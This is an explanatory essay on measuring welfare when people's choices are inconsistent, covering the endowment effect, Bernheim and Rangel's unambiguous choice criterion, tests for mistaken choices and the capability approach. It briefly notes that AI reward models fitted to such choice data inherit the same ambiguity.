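# Measuring welfare when choices are inconsistent: behavioural welfare economics, the opportunity criterion and capability standards

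## Why are inconsistent choices a problem for measuring welfare?

Welfare economics is the study of whether a change, such as a new tax or a dam, leaves people better or worse off. It requires a welfare criterion, a rule for deciding when one situation is better for a person than another. For well over half a century the usual rule has been that whatever a person would choose for herself is better for her. But behavioural economics, which studies how people actually decide, has found that people often choose differently between the same options when the wording of the question, the default or the time of day changes. The rule then gives conflicting answers about which option is better for them. Behavioural welfare economics is the attempt to assess welfare despite these inconsistencies.

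### Reading welfare from choice

A preference is a comparative judgement that belongs to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes "Anna prefers tea to coffee", which is a statement about Anna, from the impersonal claim that tea is better. Economists once thought of decisions as a search for pleasure, which they treated as a quantity. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody could measure that quantity accurately, so social scientists should use rankings instead. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to the mind. Most economists did not adopt this definition, and still take a preference to be a mental evaluation and a choice to be evidence of it.

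The method that grew out of this history is called revealed preference. *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) defines a consumer as revealing a preference for one bundle of goods over another if she buys the first when she could have afforded the second. An economist can try to work out her whole ranking of bundles from enough such choices.

For that to succeed, her choices have to hang together in at least two ways. One is transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Imagine a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. She walks into a shop with A, pays to exchange it for C, pays again to exchange C for B, and pays a third time to get A back. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents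 less, and the dealer can begin again. (The argument only works if she goes on paying however much she has already lost, and critics doubt that anybody would.)

The other condition is context-independence. Her ranking of two options should not depend on features of the situation that don't affect what the options are worth to her. Economists call such a feature a frame, or an ancillary condition. One example is which option takes effect if she does nothing. The time at which she chooses is usually another.

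In 2016, the economist Bernheim set out three premises that standard welfare economics uses to infer welfare from choice: each of us is the best judge of our own well-being; coherent, stable preferences govern our judgements; and those preferences guide our choices, because when we choose we are trying to benefit ourselves. In his example, a policy will cause a woman called Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. The premises let an economist replace the question of whether this makes her better off, which sounds like a matter of opinion, with the factual question of whether she would choose the salad over the sandwich. If she would, the premises imply that she is better off with it.

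This approach appeals to anyone who wants to avoid paternalism, because an economist can assess Norma's lunch without holding any view about salads or how Norma should live. Bernheim gives two reasons for deferring to her. Her view of her life comes first because it is her life, and her experience is private, so others can only guess how she feels. Philosophers have many objections to equating welfare with getting what one prefers, and few would defend the equation for every preference a person might have. Bernheim replies that a practical measure can capture much of what matters without being philosophically perfect.

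I think most of the weight falls on the second premise.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Suppose Norma takes the salad when the cafeteria puts salads at the front of the counter, and the sandwich when it puts sandwiches there. The question of fact then has two answers, so the economist again faces the matter of opinion.

### Mugs, snacks and lotteries

The best-known evidence comes from Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*. In one experiment, they randomly divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and marked whether they would sell it at each price on a list from $0 to $9.25. Choosers received nothing beforehand and marked whether they would rather have a mug or that amount of cash at each price. Buyers marked whether they would buy a mug at each price. The median valuation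 was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers.

Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since each would go home with either a mug or a sum of money, so a difference in wealth cannot explain the gap. Confusion about the rules and a habit of haggling do not seem to explain such gaps either. In other experiments, Kahneman and colleagues had students trade tokens with a fixed cash value and then trade mugs, pens and binoculars under the same rules. Students traded 91% of the volume that standard theory predicts for the tokens, but only 31% for the goods. Repeating the markets did not bring buying and selling prices together. The effect also appears when no money is involved. When Knetsch offered students a mug or a bar of Swiss chocolate, 56% chose the mug. Among students who already had a mug, 89% kept it, and among those who already had the chocolate, only 10%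 gave it up for a mug.

If a university can supply mugs at $5 each, the choosers' figure implies that the typical student would be better off with the $5, while the sellers' figure implies that she would be better off with the mug. The same gap appears where the stakes are higher. Thaler found in 1980 that people wanted ten to a hundred times as much money to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of sudden death as they would pay to remove an identical risk. A cost-benefit analysis of a safety rule could therefore come out for or against the rule, depending on which question the analyst asked.

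In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) grant that being told "this mug is yours" is a poor reason for valuing it at twice as much, and that in this sense the pattern looks irrational. But they point out that this doesn't settle whether the owners' $7.12 is too high or the non-owners' $3.12 is too low. Kahneman and colleagues took the gap to show that what people want really does depend on what they already have, so neither figure had to be a mistake.

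One weakness of the mug result is that each student answered under only one description, so no student was observed contradicting herself. The inconsistency is between groups, and random assignment justifies inferring that the same students would have answered differently under the other description. The second case partly addresses this weakness.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam. The healthy options were apples and bananas; the unhealthy ones included Mars bars and crisps. Each employee chose a snack for delivery a week later, and the researchers varied two things independently: whether the employee made the choice just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, and whether the snack would arrive after lunch or late in the afternoon. It makes sense to want something more filling for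 a hungrier hour. It makes much less sense for next week's snack to depend on how hungry one is today, but it did:

| Delivery in a week's time | Chose unhealthy, if choosing after lunch | Chose unhealthy, if choosing in late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| After lunch | 26% | 44% |
| Late afternoon | 56% | 78% |

When the researchers came back with the snacks, they told everyone to take whichever they liked. About seven in ten of those who had picked fruit a week earlier now took something unhealthy. Only about one in twenty switched the other way.

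Calling the fruit the true preference and the Mars bar the lapse depends on a view about healthy eating, and the economist hoped to measure welfare without relying on such views. Read and van Leeuwen offer support for both choices. They begin from the principle that the preferences that should count are those a person will have when the consequences arrive, which favours the Mars bar. Later they consider whether people who choose fruit in advance are trying to impose their better judgement on a future self, much as a smoker resolves to quit after one last cigarette. If so, there is also a good case for counting the preference for fruit.

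The third case concerns risk. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the puzzle, and the statistician Leonard Savage discussed a version of it in 1954. In the first situation a person chooses between Gamble 1 and Gamble 2, and in the second between Gamble 3 and Gamble 4. The gambles are easiest to compare as a lottery with 100 tickets, from which the person draws one:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
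|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Yet within each pair, the two gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100 (the last column), so those tickets seem to offer no reason to favour either one. Without that column, the choice between Gambles 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between Gambles 3 and 4.

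Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, turns this thought into a requirement. A gamble is worth the utility *u* of each prize multiplied by its probability, all added together. Set the utility of nothing at zero. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 then means that *u*($500,000) is greater than 0.1 × *u*($2,500,000) + 0.89 × *u*($500,000), which simplifies to

0.11 × *u*($500,000) > 0.1 × *u*($2,500,000).

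Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.1 × *u*($2,500,000) > 0.11 × *u*($500,000).

No utilities satisfy both. A consistent person takes Gambles 1 and 3, or Gambles 2 and 4, and the theory gives no grounds for calling the cautious pair more rational than the bold one. It also isn't clear that the popular choice, Gambles 1 and 4, is a mistake. Someone who makes it might say that they would feel far more bitter about drawing ticket 1 after turning down a certain half-million, and that this bitterness is a real harm. Infante and colleagues describe the principle here as less obvious than those in the other two cases.

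The conflict between choices doesn't show which one to discard in any of the three cases. Deciding requires a further standard, which is only occasionally available. Infante and colleagues mention households that buy identical energy from competing suppliers and, faced with complicated tariffs, fail to pick the cheapest. It seems safe to call that a mistake, because price ranks the tariffs independently of what the customer thinks of them. No comparable standard ranks a mug against $5, or an apple against a Mars bar. Asking people how happy they are doesn't obviously help either, since their answers shift with what has their attention at the time.

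### Four ways to go on

Economists have responded in three ways. Bernheim, building on work with Antonio Rangel, relies on choices that never conflict, ranking one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. Many other behavioural economists treat the inconsistencies as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred without them, a method the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. Robert Sugden gives up preference as the measure and judges the opportunities people have, using a test he calls the Opportunity Criterion.

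A fourth standard is the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pioneered and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed. It assesses a life by what the person is able to do and to be. A functioning is anything a person does or is, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. A capability is the real freedom to achieve a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Capability Approach* (2011) uses the example of a bicycle, which matters because it gets its owner around. Getting around is a functioning, and somebody who could cycle into town but prefers to stay at home has the capability without the functioning. Sen illustrates the difference with fasting. A person who fasts and a person who starves both go without food, but only the person who fasts could have eaten.

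Two people with identical bicycles can have very different capabilities, depending on whether they have learned to ride, whether an impairment prevents them from riding, whether local custom forbids women to cycle, and whether the roads are decent. Capability theorists call these conversion factors because they determine how much functioning a person can get out of a resource. Robeyns (2017), in *Core Ideas and the Framework*, points out that governments can change many of them. For example, a person who cannot walk is far more mobile in a town with wheelchairs, smooth roads and accessible buses than in a town without them.

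A woman who grew up where women do not cycle might choose a small sum of money over a bicycle. She may well say, sincerely, that she has never wanted a bicycle. If she doesn't want one because she was never free to ride, she has an adaptive preference, which is a preference that has adjusted to a lack of options. Sen has documented something close to this among people living in deprivation, who may lower their expectations to cope and then report being fairly content.

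Adaptive preference is a separate problem from the one that the mugs and snacks raise, and in one respect it is worse for revealed preference, because the woman's choices may be perfectly consistent. She might turn down the bicycle in the morning and in the afternoon, whether it is offered as a gift or for sale. No test for inconsistency would identify her, and a standard economist would conclude that she is better off with the money. She may be, since many people who could cycle would rather not, but her choices alone cannot show whether she is.

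Any alternative to her choices raises the question of who decides which capabilities matter, and Sen and Nussbaum disagree about the answer. Nussbaum defends a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play, and argues that every country's constitution should enshrine them. She also maintains that Sen's approach needs a definite list if it is to help answer questions of justice. Sen (2004), in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, rejects a "fixed and final" list. He holds that the right selection varies with the purpose, and that people should make it through public discussion. Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, interprets Sen as accepting a selection of capabilities for a particular task but objecting to a single list for every task. On this reading, he also wants serious consideration of the procedures for choosing. The worry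 about paternalism that made revealed preference attractive therefore also arises within the capability approach.

### Why the problem returns for AI

The same problem arises when an AI system is trained on human choices. Developers may fit a reward model, a function that scores outcomes, to records of what people picked, and then train the system to produce whatever scores well. Suppose the records were the mug data. A model fitted only to the sellers would value a mug at about $7, and one fitted only to the choosers would value it at about $3. A model fitted to both groups without distinguishing them would give a value that depended on how many of each were in the data. More records of the same kind would make that value more precise without making it a better measure of anyone's welfare. The woman who turns down the bicycle would appear in the data as someone with no use for one. Before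 fitting the model, somebody has to decide which choices should count as evidence of what is good for people, and they can't decide that from the choices alone.

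## Can welfare be judged from the choices that never conflict?

People whose choices are inconsistent in some cases still choose consistently in others. A student who values a mug more highly once she owns it may still prefer the mug to a dollar both before and after. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, build a welfare criterion from such consistent choices. They follow a person's choices when these all agree and leave the question open when they conflict.

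Choices that conflict can't all reveal what a person really wants, so deferring to them needs a different justification. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that choices give guidance simply because they are choices, so nobody has to work out what lies behind them. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) offers two kinds of defence. The first is that if someone keeps choosing A over B, and nobody can get her to take B without misleading, confusing or coercing her, we can fairly presume that she is better off with A. The second is one a libertarian might add: people have a right to run their own lives, so what they would choose should count whether or not it makes them happier. Bernheim admits that the first defence rests largely on introspection, since nobody can check it against a direct measure of well-being.

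### What belongs to the option and what belongs to the frame

The framework starts from the generalised choice situation, which Bernheim and Rangel write as (X, d). X is the set of options open to the person, and d is the ancillary condition, or frame, under which she chooses. For the student, X could be {mug, $5}, and d could be either "the mug is already yours" or "you have nothing yet".

It isn't obvious which features of a situation belong in X and which belong in d. An economist could remove any inconsistency by describing the options more fully. If the student's options are described as "keeping my mug" or $5 on one occasion and "getting a mug" or $5 on the other, she has not contradicted herself. But if the economist did this with every feature of every situation, each option would turn up only once, and the student's choices would give no guidance about anything else.

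Bernheim and Rangel distinguish the features of an option from ancillary conditions by imagining that the chooser hands her decision to a planner. A feature that stays the same when the planner chooses belongs to the option. A red car is red whoever picks it, so a planner who has to give her a red car or a green one can sensibly ask which she would have taken. A feature that changes, because it was a fact about her choosing, is an ancillary condition. Suppose she picks fruit when choosing a week ahead and a Mars bar when choosing on the day. Redescribing the options as "fruit that I choose a week ahead" and "a Mars bar that I choose on the day" would remove the conflict, but it would also leave the planner with nothing to learn from her choices. The planner's options are fruit or a Mars bar that the planner chooses, and she has never made a choice about those. To learn from her choices, the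 planner has to treat fruit as the same option whoever chooses it and whenever they do, and accept that her choices conflict.

Bernheim applies the same test to hunger. A person's hunger when she chooses a snack is an ancillary condition, but her hunger when she eats it affects what the snack is worth to her, so a full description of the snack has to include it. Only one of the two effects that Read and van Leeuwen found, the effect of hunger at the time of choosing, is therefore an inconsistency.

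The test is less decisive about the mug. Bernheim and Rangel list the labelling of an option as the status quo among their typical ancillary conditions, and treating ownership that way produces the conflict. Yet a student who owns the mug still loses something she had if a planner takes it away. If owners hold out for $7 because giving things up is unpleasant, that unpleasantness occurs whoever makes the decision, so it seems to belong to the option. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw the line between conditions and options in different places. They claim only that their method works wherever the line is drawn, and that it helps people who disagree about welfare to find the source of their disagreement. That is fair, but it means that the choice of where to draw the line settles part of the argument about welfare before the theory is applied.

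The economist also has to decide which situations count. Bernheim and Rangel call these the welfare-relevant domain, and they allow the economist to exclude situations in which the person was making a mistake. For now, we assume that all of her choices count.

### The unambiguous choice relation

The criterion is a relation, P*, that ranks option x above option y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available, in any situation that counts. Formally, let C(X, d) be the set of options she would be willing to choose in the situation (X, d). Then x P* y if and only if y is not in C(X, d) for every (X, d) in the domain where X contains both x and y. When frames don't affect her choices and those choices meet the usual consistency conditions, P* is the same as ordinary revealed preference.

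A welfare criterion is no use if it ranks options in a cycle. P* cannot do this, even though it is built from inconsistent choices. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. When all three are available, the presence of a rules out choosing b, b rules out c, and c rules out a. She would then choose nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she chooses something from every set. The same argument applies to cycles of any length.

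The proof also assumes that the domain includes every finite set of options. Bernheim and Rangel show why this matters with a person who makes four choices:

| Options available | She chooses |
|---|---|
| a, b | a |
| b, c | b |
| a, c | c |
| a, b, c | a |

Her choices from the pairs form a cycle, like those of the stamp collector who falls for the money pump. P* ranks a above b because she never takes b in the two choices where both are available. It ranks b above c for the same reason. It does not rank a against c, because she takes c from the pair and a from the trio. P* is therefore not transitive, but a is still the best of the three options because P* ranks neither of the others above it.

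Without the last row, she has no choice on record in which she takes a over c, so c stands above a and the ranking becomes circular. An economist who knew only the pairs would conclude that she could always do better, whichever of the three she had. Any choice from the trio breaks the circle (if she had picked b, then a would no longer stand above b), but the economist has to observe that choice or predict it with a model.

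Many other relations also avoid circles, including one that ranks nothing. The advantage of P* is that it ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling any choice, that is, without implying that another available option would have been better for her than the one she chose. If a rival criterion ranks x above y and P* doesn't, she must have chosen y in some situation where x was available, since otherwise P* would also have ranked x above y. Anyone who adopts the rival criterion has to call that choice a mistake.

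In 2016, Bernheim proved that P* is the only relation that has no cycles, ranks x above y whenever she never chooses y with x available, and never ranks an available alternative above the option she took in a choice that the economist has agreed to count. The last condition is open to question. Bernheim argues that the economist should already have removed every identifiable mistake when fixing the domain. But some mistakes may be impossible to identify at that stage, and any that remain count as much as other choices. A single mistake is then enough to cancel a ranking that a thousand other choices support.

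Because P* never overrules a choice, it can also leave an option among the best in a set from which the person would never choose it. In an example loosely based on an experiment by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, Bernheim and Rangel imagine a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. P* ranks neither strawberry nor buying nothing above the other. When there are thirty jams, buying nothing might be best for him, because that is what he chooses, but strawberry might also be best, because he chooses it over each of the alternatives when the decision is less overwhelming.

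Where choices never conflict, P* ranks the options clearly, but the ranking may not reflect well-being. Bernheim describes a man who can either split a prize evenly with a partner or keep all of it. He always splits it, because he would feel guilty otherwise. He might be happier if somebody else imposed the uneven division, since he would then feel no guilt. His choices cannot reveal this, because he is responsible for the result whenever he chooses, so P* ranks the even split higher. Bernheim uses the case against economists who hope to infer well-being from choices. It does count against them, but it also shows that his own criterion can rank options differently from well-being. Because P* relies only on choices, it also ranks the money above the bicycle for a woman who has always turned bicycles down, whatever the history behind her choices.

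### A mug at $5 and a reward worth waiting for

A hypothetical student with both the sellers' median valuation of $7.12 and the choosers' $3.12 shows how P* applies to the mug. If the cash is less than $3.12, she takes the mug in both positions, so the mug is better for her. If it is more than $7.12, she takes the cash in both, so the cash is better. Between those amounts, she takes the mug in one position and the cash in the other, so P* gives no ranking. A university should therefore supply mugs if they cost it $2 each and hand out the money if they cost $8, but P* does not settle the choice if they cost $5.

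The range without a ranking can be much wider when choices involve waiting. In the standard model of present bias, a person counts whatever she enjoys today in full and multiplies everything later by a factor β, which is less than one. Another factor, δ, applies once for each period of delay. If u(c₁) is the utility of what she consumes in the first period, and so on, a whole stream of consumption is worth this much to her today:

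U = u(c₁) + β[δu(c₂) + δ²u(c₃) + …]

If the present-bias factor β is 0.5 and the long-run discount factor δ is 1, any delay from today halves the value of a reward, however long it is. A person with these preferences plans to be patient from tomorrow on, but will be impatient again when tomorrow comes. Many economists judge her welfare by the long-run criterion, which keeps δ and ignores β.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* gives a different answer. In this model the ancillary condition is the decision tree, meaning the order and timing of her decisions, including any opportunity to commit herself in advance. They assume that she correctly foresees her own later choices. If every conceivable tree counts, one stream is unambiguously better than another exactly when its W is greater than the other's U, where W applies β afresh in every period:

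W = u(c₁) + βδu(c₂) + (βδ)²u(c₃) + …

Suppose she can have 10 units of utility now or x units two periods from now. The later reward has a W of 0.25x and the earlier one has a U of 10, so the later reward is unambiguously better only if x is more than 40. The earlier reward has a W of 10 and the later one has a U of 0.5x, so the earlier reward is unambiguously better only if x is less than 20. The long-run criterion doesn't discount when δ is 1, so it ranks the later reward higher whenever x is more than 10.

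| Size of the later reward | Better according to P* | Better according to the long-run criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Earlier | Earlier |
| 10 to 20 | Earlier | Later |
| 20 to 40 | No ranking | Later |
| Above 40 | Later | Later |

The limit of 20 arises because today the later reward is worth half of x to her. The limit of 40 is higher because P* ranks the later reward above the 10 only if she never takes the 10 when the later reward is available. In a simple choice today she would wait for anything above 20, but a contrived enough sequence of decisions can make her take the 10 when x is between 20 and 40.

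Let x be 30. Today she can take the 10 or wait. If she waits, next period she can take 16 immediately or keep waiting for the 30. She foresees that the 30 will then be worth only 15 to her, so she will take the 16. Today, 16 next period is worth only 8 to her, so she takes the 10, although she could have had 30. If x is above 40, no intermediate offer of this kind can make her take the 10. Next period the later reward will be worth more than 20 to her, so only an immediate reward of more than 20 could divert her, and since the prospect of that reward is worth more than 10 today, she waits whether or not she expects to be diverted.

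When x is between 10 and 20, P* and the long-run criterion contradict each other. P* favours the earlier reward here only because the model begins today, when that reward is already available. If the model began one period earlier, so that she could have committed herself in advance, P* would give no ranking for any x from 10 to 40.

Bernheim points out the even odder consequence that more in every period need not be unambiguously better. Getting 11 units in each of three periods has a W of 11 + 5.5 + 2.75 = 19.25, while getting 10 in each has a U of 10 + 5 + 5 = 20, so P* does not rank the 11s above the 10s. The trap this time is an offer, if she picks the 11s, to exchange the last two for 17 in the second period and nothing in the third. She would accept when the time came, but today that prospect is worth only 19.5 to her, so she chooses the 10s. Bernheim replies that anyone who finds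 this absurd has already judged that such a decision tree is no guide to her welfare, and should say so openly by removing it from the domain. If only single, binding decisions count, the gap between 20 and 40 disappears and P* switches at 20.

If no decision trees are excluded, the criterion is of little use over long delays. Bernheim and Rangel warn that if the periods are days and β is about 0.95, P* may be useful for problems such as short-term procrastination but not for retirement. By their formula, even with δ at 1, a reward thirty days away would have to be nearly five times as large as one today to be unambiguously better, and a reward a year away more than a hundred million times as large.

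### Compensation and changes of frame

Economists usually want to know how much better or worse off a policy leaves people, and one standard measure is the compensating variation, the smallest payment that would make up for a change. When a person's choices conflict, two payments could fit that definition, and Bernheim and Rangel keep both. The upper measure, CV-A, is the payment above which the person would unambiguously choose the new situation, with the money, over the old one. The lower measure, CV-B, is the payment below which the person would unambiguously choose the old situation. If somebody takes away the student's mug, CV-A is $7.12 and CV-B is $3.12.

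CV-A and CV-B can be closer than that. Suppose someone buys six cups of coffee a week at $4 and four cups at $6, with her demand falling steadily in between. When the price rises from $4 to $6, she still spends $24 a week but gets two fewer cups, which her demand implies were worth $10 to her. Now suppose that frames, such as a number somebody happens to mention before she decides, can push what she would pay for any cup up or down by a fifth. Bernheim and Rangel's formula for such cases values the lost cups at the top of the range for CV-A, which gives $12, and at the bottom for CV-B, which gives $8. Preventing the price rise is then definitely worthwhile if it costs less than $8 a week for each such customer, and definitely not if it costs more than $12.

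A change of frame alone always counts as ambiguous. Suppose the cafeteria moves its salads to the front of the counter and Norma switches from a sandwich to a salad. Neither is unambiguously better for her, because she has chosen each when the other was available. For any such change, CV-A is never below zero and CV-B is never above it.

The same goes for any change of wording, order or labelling that leaves the options as they were. This is a serious restriction because such changes, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call nudges, are among the best-known policies to come out of behavioural economics. Nobody can use P* to show that a pure nudge helps or harms anyone without first arguing that choices made in one of the frames should not count.

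### How much does P* leave open?

Some economists think P* leaves far too many options unranked. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, report that Rubinstein and Salant, as well as Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, have argued that P* might rank rather few pairs. In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) assume that a person's choices vary because some cognitive process distorts her underlying preferences. An economist who understood the process could try to reverse it, and so rank options that P* cannot.

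Part of the reply is a proof by Bernheim and Rangel that as a person's choices approach those of a consistent chooser, P* approaches the standard ranking, and CV-A and CV-B approach the standard figure. So the gaps should be small when the inconsistencies are small. Bernheim holds that large gaps reflect "the limits of our knowledge" and that it is honest to admit them. This is a good argument against filling a gap by guessing which choices to trust, but it is less help to an official who still has to set a default or approve a budget.

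Bouacida and Martin measured how large the gaps are in practice, using two data sets. In one, 102 students chose among plans for receiving €48 in instalments. The plans came in two groups of four, and the students chose from every possible combination within each group. Just over half of the students (54) chose inconsistently. For them, P* still ranked 80% of the pairs on average, and it left an average of 1.32 plans as candidates for the best in each set. The other data set recorded ten years of grocery shopping by 1,193 people living alone. All of them were inconsistent at some point, yet P* ranked 99.2% of the pairs of shopping bundles on average.

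These figures are better than the critics' argument would suggest, but neither data set is a hard test. Neither was collected by deliberately varying the frame, and adding frames can only remove rankings. The grocery figure also covers about 120 bundles per shopper over ten years, so most shoppers probably bought each bundle only once and had little chance to contradict themselves about it. Because the records do not include a choice from every possible set, P* contained cycles for 19% of the shoppers, as it does in the three-option example when the last row is missing. A high average can also mislead because P* leaves open every comparison on which a person's choices conflict, and policymakers often need help with those comparisons.

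Sometimes the gap turns out not to matter. Bernheim describes a study, with Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov, of American workplace pension plans in which the default contribution rate has a powerful effect on how much employees save. Employees behave as if opting out of the default were extremely costly. Most behavioural explanations imply that in some other frame the cost would look tiny, so one would expect the welfare effect of a default to depend heavily on which frame counts. But only the people who opt out bear the cost, and they tend to be the ones for whom it looks low to begin with. Counting it in full or discounting it heavily therefore made little difference to the results. (A default determines who has to go to the trouble of opting out, so changing one is more than a pure change of frame.)

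Gaps in the ranking also make it easier for an outcome to count as efficient. Bernheim and Rangel extend the usual definition, so that an outcome is efficient if no feasible alternative ranks above it in everybody's P*. They prove that if all choices count and firms maximise profits, every competitive market equilibrium is efficient in this sense, however inconsistent consumers are. Sugden has a comparable theorem about opportunities. The result is very general, but this is partly because inconsistency weakens the test. The more often people contradict themselves, the fewer alternatives everyone would unambiguously choose over a given outcome, and the more outcomes count as efficient.

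Bernheim and Rangel grant that over a domain of all conceivable situations, the conflicts between choices "might render choice essentially useless as a normative guide". An economist would then have to use a smaller domain, for example by leaving out situations that confuse or manipulate the person. In such cases, how much P* can rank depends on how good the reasons are for leaving choices out.

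## How can a choice be shown to be a mistake?

P* cannot rank two options if even one choice contradicts the ranking. Excluding choices shown to be mistakes, which Bernheim and Rangel call pruning, can therefore let P* rank more pairs. For example, P* does not rank the mug against $5 while the student's valuations as an owner and as a non-owner both count. If an economist could show that her valuation as an owner was a mistake and exclude it, the $5 would be unambiguously better for her.

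But setting aside her other answer would make the mug better, just as unambiguously, so pruning needs a justification that doesn't come from the economist's own opinion of the mug. And once an economist excludes some purchases as mistakes, the proof that competitive markets are efficient no longer applies. A market may then be inefficient simply because people keep making those mistakes.

### Looking for mistakes in the pattern of choices

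Some possible rules for pruning use only the choices themselves, and Bernheim and Rangel find problems with all of them. One such rule keeps a set of choices that are consistent with each other and drops the rest. Many sets pass this test, since even a single choice is consistent on its own. The rule can't determine which of the student's answers to drop, because her answers as an owner are consistent with each other and so are her answers as a non-owner.

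Trusting simple decisions over complicated ones seems more promising, since people presumably understand a choice between two things better than a choice among thirty. But counting only choices between pairs can produce a circular ranking, as it would for the person whose circle was broken only by the choice from a, b and c together.

The economist could also go with the choice a person makes most often. If someone nearly always takes x over y, perhaps the rare exceptions are slips. But it isn't clear how to count, because anyone can invent endless small variations on a frame. A present-biased person, for example, is patient about Friday's treats on every day until Friday. Counting days therefore favours patience, but counting the decisions people actually face may favour impatience, if they mostly decide on Friday. A rare choice might also be the correct one, if the person understands what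 is on offer only in an unusual frame.

### Misunderstanding the options

These rules all ignore how the person came to choose. Suppose a man picks x when somebody describes the options aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. The choices alone give no reason to favour x or y. But if we learn that the room was dark, or an eye doctor certifies that he was blind, we will go by x. Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding a choice when the person was wrong about her options. Her attention or memory may have failed, she may have forecast the consequences badly, or she may have been slow to learn from experience.

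In 2016 Bernheim turned this idea into a two-part test to avoid the circularity of the usual definition. That definition says a mistake is a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, and her true preferences are whatever she reveals when she isn't making mistakes. Under Bernheim's test, a choice is a mistake if her understanding of the options conflicts with information she had, which he calls characterisation failure, and she would choose differently without the misunderstanding.

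Suppose Norma has looked inside a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She misremembers the pears as bananas, which she likes better than apples, and takes the yellow box. Her choice is a mistake if she would switch to the red box after looking again. Her false belief alone doesn't make it a mistake, because she may also like pears better than apples. To show that it is a mistake, an economist needs to know only that she was wrong about the pears and would have switched, not that she was expecting bananas.

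Regret alone doesn't show that a choice was a mistake. If Norma opens the box and wishes she had the apples, her judgement may have changed, but if she exclaims that she had forgotten about the pears, that is evidence of a mistake. A bad outcome isn't enough either. Somebody who turns down insurance and then has a fire may have understood the odds.

Bernheim also applies the test to American visitors who step in front of London buses because they looked only to the left. The visitors know which side the traffic comes from, people often cross roads without thinking, and the same visitors wait when they notice the bus. These facts are better evidence of a mistake than the choice seeming obviously stupid, because that standard would let economists overrule any choice they found stupid.

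Mistakes are harder to show in cases of self-control. For drug addiction, Bernheim and Rangel rely on neuroscience. One system in the brain learns how well cues, such as the sight of a familiar bar, predict a reward, and addictive drugs make it exaggerate the connection. An addict who chooses in the presence of those cues is therefore acting on a faulty forecast. Bernheim and Rangel would rather rely on what the addict chooses in other conditions, for example when committing to something in advance. Bernheim warns against extending this evidence about drugs to everyone who gives in to temptation or puts off saving.

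None of this allows an economist to call a choice mistaken just because its goal seems poor. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, consider the complaint that people who drink a lot of sugary drinks give too little weight to their health. A critic could try to show that these people care about their health but don't think about it when they buy a drink, that they underestimate the risk of disease, or that they don't realise what the disease would do to their lives. Each of these would be a misunderstanding. If somebody understands all of this and still thinks the drink is worth it, no further fact can prove them wrong. The test also doesn't exclude the choice of the woman who turns down a bicycle, if she knows what it would do for her.

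### Price tags and compound interest

In American shops the price on the shelf usually leaves out sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, had a grocery store post tax-inclusive prices for 750 products for three weeks. The new labels did not change what customers owed for each product, but demand for those products fell by 8%. They also found that state alcohol taxes reduce drinking more when the posted price includes them than when the cashier adds them at the till.

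The natural conclusion is that shoppers overlook a tax they can't see, so an economist should exclude what they buy under the ordinary tags and go by what they buy under the full ones. Bernheim thinks this approach is legitimate but that the researchers assumed the misunderstanding instead of proving it. Most of the evidence from their survey of shoppers leaving the store suggested that people knew about the taxes. Shoppers may have known but not thought about the tax at the shelf, which would count as a misunderstanding if someone could show it. Or the new tags may have put them off buying by making them dwell on handing money to the government. The alcohol results make this second explanation less likely, since a tax hidden in the price of a beer is hard to notice, but they don't show what buyers were thinking.

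Bernheim, Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi tried to show that some choices are mistakes by asking people to value the same investment under two descriptions. In Bernheim's illustration, one asset is $10 growing at 6% a day, compounded daily, for 15 days, and the other pays $24 in 15 days. Their payoffs are within a few cents of each other. Someone who forgets about compounding will calculate that the first pays only $19, and may offer less for it.

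A gap between the two offers doesn't prove a mistake, because the two descriptions might bring different considerations to mind. So the researchers also test whether people understand compound interest. If someone fails the test, that is a reason to exclude their offer for the complicated asset and keep their offer for the simple one, which requires no calculation.

Suppose he would pay $20 for the simple version and $16 for the complicated one. At a price of $18 he turns down the complicated asset and loses $2, since it is worth $20 to him. He can lose at most $4. If the price is equally likely to fall anywhere in a wide range, his average loss rises with the square of the gap between the two amounts he would pay, because doubling the gap doubles both the range of prices at which he makes a mistake and the typical loss when he does.

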